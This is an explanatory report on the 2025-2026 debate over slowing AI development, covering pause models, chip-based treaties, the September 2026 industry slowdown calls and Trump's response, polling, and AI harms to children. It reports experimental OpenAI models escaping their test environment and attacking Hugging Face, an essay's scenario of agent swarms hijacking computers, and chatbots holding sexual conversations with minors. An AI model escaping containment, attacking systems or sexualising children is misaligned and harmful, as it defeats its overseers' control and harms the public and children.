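| Less than 1.6 times as bad | Race | Race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad | Pause | Race |
| More than 8.9 times as bad | Pause | Pause |

The skeptics are right about the top row. In the middle row, a pause holds as long as each state believes the other is keeping to it, so inspections could determine whether it holds. If one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which it prefers to pause but the other races to catch up, as American opponents of a pause fear China would.

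The model shows that a mutual pause can be rational, but it doesn't show that China or the United States would agree to one. Roussel and colleagues say there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Their "pause" is also milder than a ban, since a state that pauses runs no risk and may still win. The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers, whose estimates vary widely. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition.

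They argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would move states down the table. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Can anyone contain software?

Even governments that wanted to stop AI might be unable to. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quotes Andreessen contrasting AI with plutonium, which is hard to obtain. He wrote that AI is only "math and code" and is already publicly available.

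Andreessen is right that AI is harder to control than plutonium when anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall every copy of a file. But building a more capable model is more like obtaining plutonium than he allows, because it takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that only a few companies can make.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is built around those chips. Governments would locate the existing ones, track new ones and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips together outside a monitored facility, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also limit how much computing developers could use to train a model:

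- **Above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations:** prohibited.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** no approval needed.

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computing that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. The limit still might not remain effective for long, because researchers keep finding ways to build better models with the same amount of computing. The agreement would therefore also restrict some AI research, and inspectors would enforce this by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers. These measures would make the agreement harder to evade, but they would also give governments more control over what scientists may study.

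The claim that nobody can contain AI also fits badly with the argument about China. If rivals can copy whatever American companies build, the United States cannot keep a long lead by building faster. And if limiting chip sales can keep China behind, then governments can control something AI developers need. Someone could still believe that a lead of a few months is worth having and a worldwide halt is impossible, but this is a more modest position than Andreessen's.

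### Large companies, open models and the state

Opponents of regulation also fear that it would leave too few companies in control of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen wanted companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they liked, but did not want large companies to design rules that only they could meet. Thierer told Congress that American AI developers risked being caught between European regulation and a growing number of state and local rules. Start-ups would probably find it hardest to deal with both.

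Open models, which anyone can download and change, are especially vulnerable to restrictions. A majority of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted the most powerful AI systems to have a guaranteed off switch. A company that runs its model on its own computers could try to provide one, but the developer of an open model cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. A law requiring an off switch could therefore amount to a ban on the most powerful open models, even if nobody who voted for it intended that.

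R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that fear of open models is causing the US to lose ground to China. Policymakers became nervous about open models after DeepSeek released one, R1. The paper's concern is presumably that programmers around the world will build on Chinese models if American companies stop offering open models of their own.

Lawmakers can protect small developers by applying rules only to the largest training runs. This would not help a small company that hoped to train a model that large, but most small companies already cannot afford the chips. Open models help attackers as well as start-ups. ControlAI says that releasing them is one of the ways AI companies have undermined American security.

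Government control of AI also concentrates power. According to the R Street Institute, the Sanders-Casar bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause development indefinitely and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and Thielman call this authoritarian. Scher and colleagues admit that their own agreement would create some authoritarian risk, though they expect less of it than on the present course. The objection is strong against a ban that requires governments to watch chips and researchers everywhere, but much weaker against a safety test for a handful of companies.

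### A worked example

Whether to delay AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm the delay would do, and whether the delay would make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a one-year delay would lead to 2 million deaths by postponing medical advances, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people on Earth. These numbers and the risks in the table are invented.

| Risk without a delay | Risk with a delay | Expected effect on deaths from catastrophe | Deaths from the delay | Overall |
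|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 80 million fewer | 2 million | 78 million fewer deaths |
| 5% | 5% | No change | 2 million | 2 million more deaths |
| 5% | 5.1% | 8 million more | 2 million | 10 million more deaths |
| 0.001% | 0% | 80,000 fewer | 2 million | 1.92 million more deaths |

People who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a delay. A delay saves lives if researchers use the year to make AI safer. If they learn nothing, it only causes deaths, and if a more careless rival takes the lead, it also makes the catastrophe more likely. In the last row, the risk is so small that even eliminating it would not justify the delay.

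With these numbers, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of extinction, or even be sure that a delay would lower the risk, though campaigners for a pause may find the low threshold encouraging. Counting future generations would make the loss from a catastrophe much greater. Andreessen hopes the world's population will grow to 50 billion or more, so by his own values extinction would be an even greater loss.

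### Are both sides wrong about speed?

Accelerationists want AI to become more capable quickly so that people get the benefits sooner, while campaigners for a pause want slower progress so that people stay safe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think both camps wrongly assume that AI's capabilities alone will determine what happens to society. They announced a new nonprofit research organization, STABL, to study the alternative.

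Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously that AI could transform society, and whether the person takes seriously the bottlenecks, meaning the laws, habits and organizations that slow such changes down. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics accept that AI could transform society but neglect the bottlenecks. Other people notice the bottlenecks but treat existing institutions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues accept both ideas and conclude that the institutions need reform. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

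Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts predict that superhuman AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and skeptics reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the skeptics are right about trials but should also ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

This matters for Andreessen's claim that any slowdown leads to deaths. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, delaying AI for a year might lead to few deaths, and speeding up trials would save more lives than avoiding the delay. But if they can test every new drug, discovering one a year later means patients get it a year later.

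Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. They think this has happened with people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand misuse and accidents.

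However, bottlenecks may slow the benefits of AI more than the dangers. A drug company has to get a regulator's approval, while a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without it. Resilience is a sensible defense against that kind of attack, because hospitals can repair their systems and prepare for the next one. It is less reassuring to people who fear a superhuman system that leaves no chance to recover.

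The case for leaving AI development unrestricted also depends on whether AI systems can take over AI research, which could make progress too fast for institutions to keep up. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents, although AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the argument for slowing development will strengthen, even for people who now expect human institutions to set the pace.

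## What happened when AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower AI development. President Trump called the danger a hoax. Two weeks later, he signed a voluntary safety accord with some of those executives, but he continued to oppose strict regulation. Polls suggest that Republicans' and Democrats' views diverged, but they do not show an increase in overall public support for slowing AI down.

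### The warnings

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which stores code and AI models for other developers. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human employee worked, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

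Within days Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was open to slowing down, perhaps alongside other laboratories (The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026)).

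On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had become good enough at building its own successors that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He also thought the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the AI agents had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

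He proposed three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators:** Each leading company gives independent experts lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies:** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
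3. **Global coordination:** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, and work out how to verify them.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the pause campaigners requested in 2023 made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he believed current models were informative enough that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument responds to the objection that a delay achieves nothing unless researchers use the time well.

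Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that the pace should be slower. Altman acknowledged that slowing down would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Musk joined the calls for more government oversight. But it was easy for them to agree because nobody had said how much slower AI development should be. Amodei did not put numbers on his own proposal until November.

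### Robots marching into cities

On Monday, September 14, Trump replied with six posts on Truth Social. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would take over and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" to get rid of everyone (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

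The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was giving an interview on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. They agreed there was too much alarm about AI. Huang had previously called the risks overblown, and his company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

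Amodei's main scenario had no robots in it:

| | The warning as Trump described it | The warning in Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| What does the damage | Robots | AI agents, which are software |
| Where | Cities | Computer networks |
| What happens | The robots get rid of everyone | Agents take over the internet, with worse damage possible as AI improves |
| When | No date | Perhaps within 6 to 12 months |
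| What to do | Nothing new, because it is a hoax | Outside evaluators, limits on speed, international coordination |

Terminator-style framing usually appears in discussions of AI as a warning or a joke, but Trump used it to reject a proposal. The film version of the danger is the easiest to disbelieve because people can see that no robots are coming. A listener can agree with Trump about that without considering whether software could hijack millions of computers, which the absence of robots neither supports nor rules out.

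Leaving *The Terminator* out of a warning about AI doesn't always prevent ridicule. Amodei wrote about botnets and evaluators, but President Trump still responded by invoking marching robots. Trump used the image again a week later, when he mocked people who expected that "robots are going to attack us".

Others had raised the idea that AI might kill everyone before Trump did. Coxon had accused the companies of racing toward a superintelligence that could threaten humanity, and the news agency AFP described global concern about a possible "extinction event". Amodei also listed loss of control among the serious risks. Trump was therefore more accurate about how high some people thought the stakes were than about how they expected a disaster to happen. His main practical argument, that a slowdown would help China, does not depend on robots.

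It is not known whether the ridicule persuaded anyone. The experiments with pictures of film villains and with the phrase "killer robots" tested frightening uses of the image, not mocking ones. To find out, researchers could show all participants Amodei's warning, randomly give half a reply about marching robots and the other half a reply about China, and compare how many in each group still wanted a slowdown.

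### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Trump also compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change and with the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. Basu says this puts a complicated debate into the "partisan grammar" of hoaxes, conspiracies and traitors. The comparisons move attention from the technology to the people warning about it. Someone who already believes climate scientists made up a crisis can decide what to think about Amodei without learning anything about AI.

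David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. As the September warnings spread, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and growing competition from open-source AI.

Wealthy donors pay for much of the work on existential risk, as critics of the press had pointed out years earlier. That funding does not explain well why the heads of rival companies agreed with Amodei, especially Musk, who had worked in Trump's administration the year before. Competition is a more plausible motive, because a free model takes customers from companies that charge for theirs. To make that case, Sacks would have to show that the leaders' proposals would burden open models more than their own companies' models.

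Trump gave a different explanation. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him asking when business leaders had ever requested regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His suggestion that regulation would ruin the companies contradicts Sacks's 2025 accusation that Anthropic was seeking regulation for its own advantage.

Trump's question is still a good one, and Amodei's essay suggests an answer. He argued that if every leading company slows down together, none has to give up its commercial advantage. This makes his motives easier to understand, but it also means Anthropic would give up less under his proposal than by slowing down alone.

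Stocks slipped on the morning of September 14 as investors considered the prospect of less spending on data centers. One morning's trading is only weak evidence against the idea that the warnings were a sales pitch to investors.

### From a hoax to a voluntary accord

On September 21, Trump again dismissed the danger, but he wrote "We will be careful" and promised that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to" (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026)). This is close to Andreessen's view that existing law can deal with misuse. That approach suits fraud better than a swarm of agents that nobody told to commit a crime, because prosecutors usually charge people, and only after the damage is done.

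On September 29, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its four voluntary steps included strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check that they worked, and a committee of each company's board to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, although a constitution, unlike the accord, is enforceable in court (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

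The accord overlaps with Amodei's first step, though an auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day. Controls, audits and board reviews do not limit how fast a company may build more capable AI, so they fell short of the slowdown several signatories had just requested. According to the accord, it might "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. At the White House, Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

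The White House also set up a hotline with China that month for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised. The hotline and the accord on safety controls suggest that the president accepts that AI can go wrong, even though he does not want anyone to slow it down. Both would be hard to explain if he believed the danger was a hoax.

On October 4, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The task force was also to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, so its work went beyond the race with China.

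The name came from Trump's campaign to replace "artificial intelligence". He had told government agencies to use "super intelligence" instead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). People campaigning to ban "superintelligence" mean AI far more capable than today's. If Trump's usage spreads, polls about banning superintelligence could become harder to interpret, because some people will think the question refers to the chatbot on their phone.

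Trump's language softened further in early November. In September he had wanted no guardrail except himself, but now he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. His tone had changed much more than his policy, since in both months he accepted some precautions and opposed the binding limits that would slow development.

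### Calls for more than a slowdown

The warnings also helped people who wanted to go further than the company leaders. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

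The nonprofits ask for a halt, which Amodei rejects. Still, their argument is a natural one, because when a company publicly says its product could be catastrophic, people will ask why it is allowed to keep making it. One possible drawback of the suit is that other executives may keep their worries private if lawyers can use an executive's warning against the company.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to improve later models.

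Anthropic had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman called the same day for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. He still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

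Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, thought this was hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and had likened Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver needs to stop. He supposed that once AI was improving itself, it might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

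The arithmetic is a fair criticism of the waiting period, which Amodei himself called "a first small step". The postponed training run is better evidence that Anthropic meant what it said in September, because a six-week delay gives rivals six weeks to gain ground, while signing the White House accord gave them no advantage.

### Did public opinion move?

In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll of September 24 to 28, less than two weeks after Trump's posts, 64% said so. Neither the warnings nor the president's reply seems to have changed this opinion much.

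The two polls differ too much in method to support that reading. About 16% of Pew's respondents gave none of the three answers about pace, compared with about 1% of AP-NORC's. Among those who gave one of the three answers, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% in Pew's February poll and 65% in AP-NORC's September poll. The polls can therefore show a one-point rise if people without an opinion are included, or a ten-point fall if they are excluded.

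With samples of 5,119 and 2,140, random sampling alone could also produce a difference of about two and a half points in either direction, and somewhat more after the pollsters' adjustments. Even if the questions had been identical, the results would be consistent with a true rise of three points or a small fall.

A clear rise would also have been hard to explain, because between February and September people heard about the Hugging Face attack, rising electricity bills, new data centers and an election campaign. YouGov titled a September article *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, but any of these developments could have caused a rise over several months.

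No available survey seems to compare public opinion just before September 12 with opinion just after September 14. The best evidence would come from asking the same question in the same way at both times. A survey already under way that weekend would also help, because researchers could compare people interviewed on Friday with people interviewed on Tuesday. YouGov's questions in May and July come closest to a repeated measure, but both predate the essay. Most participants in the August focus groups still had not heard of the Hugging Face attack.

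Interviews from that week give only a limited picture of how people reacted. Maliyka Muhammad, a 46-year-old New Yorker, told AFP, "We unleashed the beast," an example of the Pandora's box frame, but wanted steps to "rein it in" rather than a ban. Coleman Barton, a consultant from Memphis, thought AI might be an "obstacle or blessing".

In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Some of them disapprove of nearly everything he does, so the figure does not measure how many rejected his claim of a hoax.

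### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

A change in one party can disappear in a national average. Two polls from before and after the episode suggest that Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI:

| Share who said AI was moving too fast | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2026 | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| AP-NORC, late September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

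Democrats gave almost the same answer both times, while the Republican share was 14 points lower in September. This is what one would expect if Trump's posts had persuaded only his supporters. The drop would also reverse an earlier trend, since Annenberg found that Republican support for more regulation rose between spring and summer.

The comparison is still only suggestive. YouGov and AP-NORC recruit their panels differently, so the Republicans in one may differ from those in the other. Other explanations are possible too. Trump had opposed a slowdown long before September, and people may have repeated their party's line more readily as the midterm elections approached.

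Republicans do not seem to have followed Trump in opposing rules. Quinnipiac's poll, published on September 30, found 86% support for independent safety standards even if they slowed development. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, at least 53% of them must have supported the standards, even if every other respondent did. If 90% of the others did, the Republican figure would be about 77%. Republicans can support outside checks on AI companies while believing that AI is advancing at the right speed and dismissing fears of marching robots.

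## What is the worry about AI, children and sexual material?

Worries about AI and sexual material concern harm that is already happening, so they do not depend on anyone's forecast about superhuman machines. They cover four problems that people often run together, although the problems differ in who uses the AI and who comes to harm:

| Problem | Who uses the AI | Who comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
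| A child comes across adult material through a chatbot or image tool | The child | The child |
| A companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, has a sexual conversation with a minor | The child | The child |
| Someone makes a fake sexual image of a real person | Often another student | The person in the picture, who may never have used AI |
| Someone makes images or videos of child sexual abuse | An offender of any age | Real children, when the material depicts them |

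The last two problems overlap. A fake nude picture of a 15-year-old counts as child abuse imagery, and making one can be a felony in the United States, even for a classmate who meant it as a joke. The distinctions still matter because an age limit on a chatbot can protect only the children who use it.

### Adult material

*Teens in the AI Era* (2026) has the most detailed figures. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about technology, surveyed 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the report in the fall of 2025. Of these, 44% had seen sexual content they believed AI had made, and 79% of that group had come across it by accident.

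Of the teenagers who had seen such content, 82% had seen it on social media, 41% on pornography websites and 16% on chatbot platforms. The chatbot group is about 7% of all teenagers. A parent who blocked every chatbot would therefore not prevent most of this exposure.

The 44% figure is less precise than it looks because teenagers cannot always tell what AI has made. One 15-year-old girl told the researchers that what she saw on TikTok and Instagram left her confused about what was real. The survey's definition was also broad enough to include pictures of people in revealing clothing. When Common Sense Media (2026) announced the results in July, it described all of this material as "explicit", which overstates what the survey measured.

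AI also does not seem to have increased the share of teenagers who see pornography of any kind. That share was 73% in the nonprofit's 2023 report and 74% in this survey. AI may still have changed what they see or how often they see it.

#### OpenAI's plan for adult content

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic content on ChatGPT for verified adults. According to Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that the plan would "backfire hard" because parents would not trust the company's age filters. The lawyer Jenny Kim accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs".

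eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* reports that OpenAI missed the feature's December 2025 launch date after Sam Altman moved staff to more urgent work, and that the delay also gave the company more time to improve its age checks. In March 2026, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. It wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

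Some employees had doubted that "Adult Mode" fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors thought it risked the company's reputation for little profit. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the product, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The plan still had no launch date in September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT was still refusing erotic requests from adults.

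Several of these objections were about adults as well as children. An adult can also become too attached to a chatbot, and a perfect age check would not prevent that.

### Companion chatbots

Nearly three in four American teenagers had used an AI companion by mid-2025, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Of those users, 34%, or about a quarter of all teenagers, had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done.

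This figure is a poor measure of sexual conversations because of the question the survey asked. A teenager can feel uncomfortable about an insult or bad advice, and the survey also counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them as companions, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The figure could also be too low, because some teenagers may not recognize a conversation as inappropriate or may not want to report it. The sample of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 was large enough.

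Tests of the products give more direct evidence. CBS News reported that Common Sense Media tested several popular AI companions and found that their age restrictions were ineffective and that the companions could produce sexual material. The nonprofit recommended that nobody under 18 use them. Such tests show what a product can do, but not how many children have encountered sexual material while using it.

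#### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had permitted the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). But the 200-page document ruled out describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Meta responded that the document did not comply with its broader policies.

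The document is stronger evidence against Meta than a shocking conversation would be, because a company can describe one bad conversation as a malfunction. Here, someone had considered how a chatbot should treat a child and written that romance was acceptable. The report did not establish how many children had such conversations.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an investigation the next day (Hawley's office, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’*, 2025). Meta then stopped its chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with teenagers and limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new rules "interim changes", according to The Decoder (2025).

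#### The lawsuits

The best-known lawsuits over chatbots and children are mainly about suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who was deeply attached to an AI companion, killed himself in 2024, and TechRound says his death brought national attention to the issue. His mother sued Character.AI, the company behind the companion, and also alleged that the chatbot had held sexual conversations with her son. Character.AI added parental controls in December 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

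The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son in how to end his life, although it had also given him links to expert help. Sexual material is not central to their case.

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints concern delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The suits are evidence of alarm about chatbots and children, but they are not evidence that chatbots often have sexual conversations with minors.

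#### ChatGPT for Teens

The protections OpenAI refers to include a separate teen version of its chatbot, launched in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes limits on explicit sexual content and a ban on romantic or sexualized roleplay. This version should also avoid romantic language, claims to have feelings, and anything that encourages a teenager to depend on it emotionally.

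Parents who link their account to a teenager's can block use at certain hours and change some settings. They also receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, but they cannot read the conversations. This lets a teenager ask about sex or sexuality in private, though a parent may never learn of a disturbing exchange.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" after finding that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some promised safeguards did not work as OpenAI had described. The rating covers the whole product, so it does not show how often the sexual-content limits fail. It is still a good reason not to treat a company's list of safeguards as proof that they work.

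### Fake sexual images of real people

In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used an app to make fake nude images of more than 30 female classmates from photos on social media. The school suspended one boy, and the girls had to keep attending classes with the boys responsible. In Louisiana, a middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making such images of her. *Teens in the AI Era* describes both cases and notes similar ones in dozens of American schools.

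The report also collects surveys by other organizations. They measure different things, so the percentages should not be added together or read as a trend:

| Who asked | What young people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, 2024 | Knowing someone who had used AI to make nude images of other children | 10% of those aged 9 to 17 |
| Thorn, 2025 | Knowing a target of fake nudes | 13% |
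| Thorn, 2025 | Being a direct victim | 6% |
| Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025 | Hearing of fake sexual images of someone connected with their school | 12% of high school students |
| Common Sense Media, fall 2025 | Having made AI sexual content of any kind | 8% of those aged 13 to 17 |

Many students can hear about the same incident. If a boy makes an image of one classmate and the whole school finds out, a thousand students could truthfully say they have heard of an incident. The share who reported being victims, 6%, is therefore the most useful figure for the scale of the harm, although it leaves out teenagers who don't know that an image of them exists.

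By Common Sense Media's figures, about one in ten teenagers had seen AI sexual material of themselves or someone they knew. Its press release gave the share as "almost a quarter" of teenagers, but that was 24% of those who had seen any AI sexual content. About 5% of all teenagers had seen such content of themselves, which is close to Thorn's 6%. Not all of them were victims, since some teenagers make these images of themselves.

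Boys were more likely than girls to have made AI sexual content (11% compared with 4%). Among teenagers who had made it or knew someone who had, 63% said it depicted themselves or people they knew.

The problem seems to be growing in Britain, where children can use a service called Report Remove to ask for help getting sexual images of themselves off the internet. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports about images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may not have been made with AI, and the increase may partly come from more children learning about the service.

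#### The Grok scandal

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce fake sexual images of real people, including children. The AFP report on OpenAI's plans describes "global condemnation", and Travis M. mentions investigations in several countries. In January, Musk's social network X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

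In the Westfield case, students used an app designed to make nude images. Grok was a general-purpose chatbot on a large social network, so people who would never have looked for a specialized app already had access to it. A government can try to ban apps that have no other purpose, but for a general image tool, it has to decide which uses the company must block.

### AI-made child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, publishes the most regular counts. It found 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

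The modest 14% rise hides a large shift from images to videos. The foundation found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026)). It described this as a rise of 26,362%, a figure that is so large mostly because it found so few videos in 2024. Many of the videos included recognizable real children.

If the total rose by 14%, it must have been about 7,000 in 2024, and nearly all of those were images. The foundation counted about 4,600 images in 2025, so it seems to have found about a third fewer images than in 2024, but more videos.

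That fall makes the newest increase look larger against 2025 alone. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it now gives for all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be almost three times the 2025 total but less than twice the 2024 total, a serious increase by either comparison. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

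These numbers include only what the foundation's analysts found, which may be a small part of what exists. They are also not counts of children, because one creator may produce a large set of images of the same child, as Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains. A few collections can therefore change the total considerably. The number of reports that contained such material is less affected by this, and it rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026)). Some of the material appeared on AI companion sites and in advertisements on mainstream social media.

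### How age assurance works

Companies that want to treat children differently have to know which users are children. Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. OpenAI uses three methods, which OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes:

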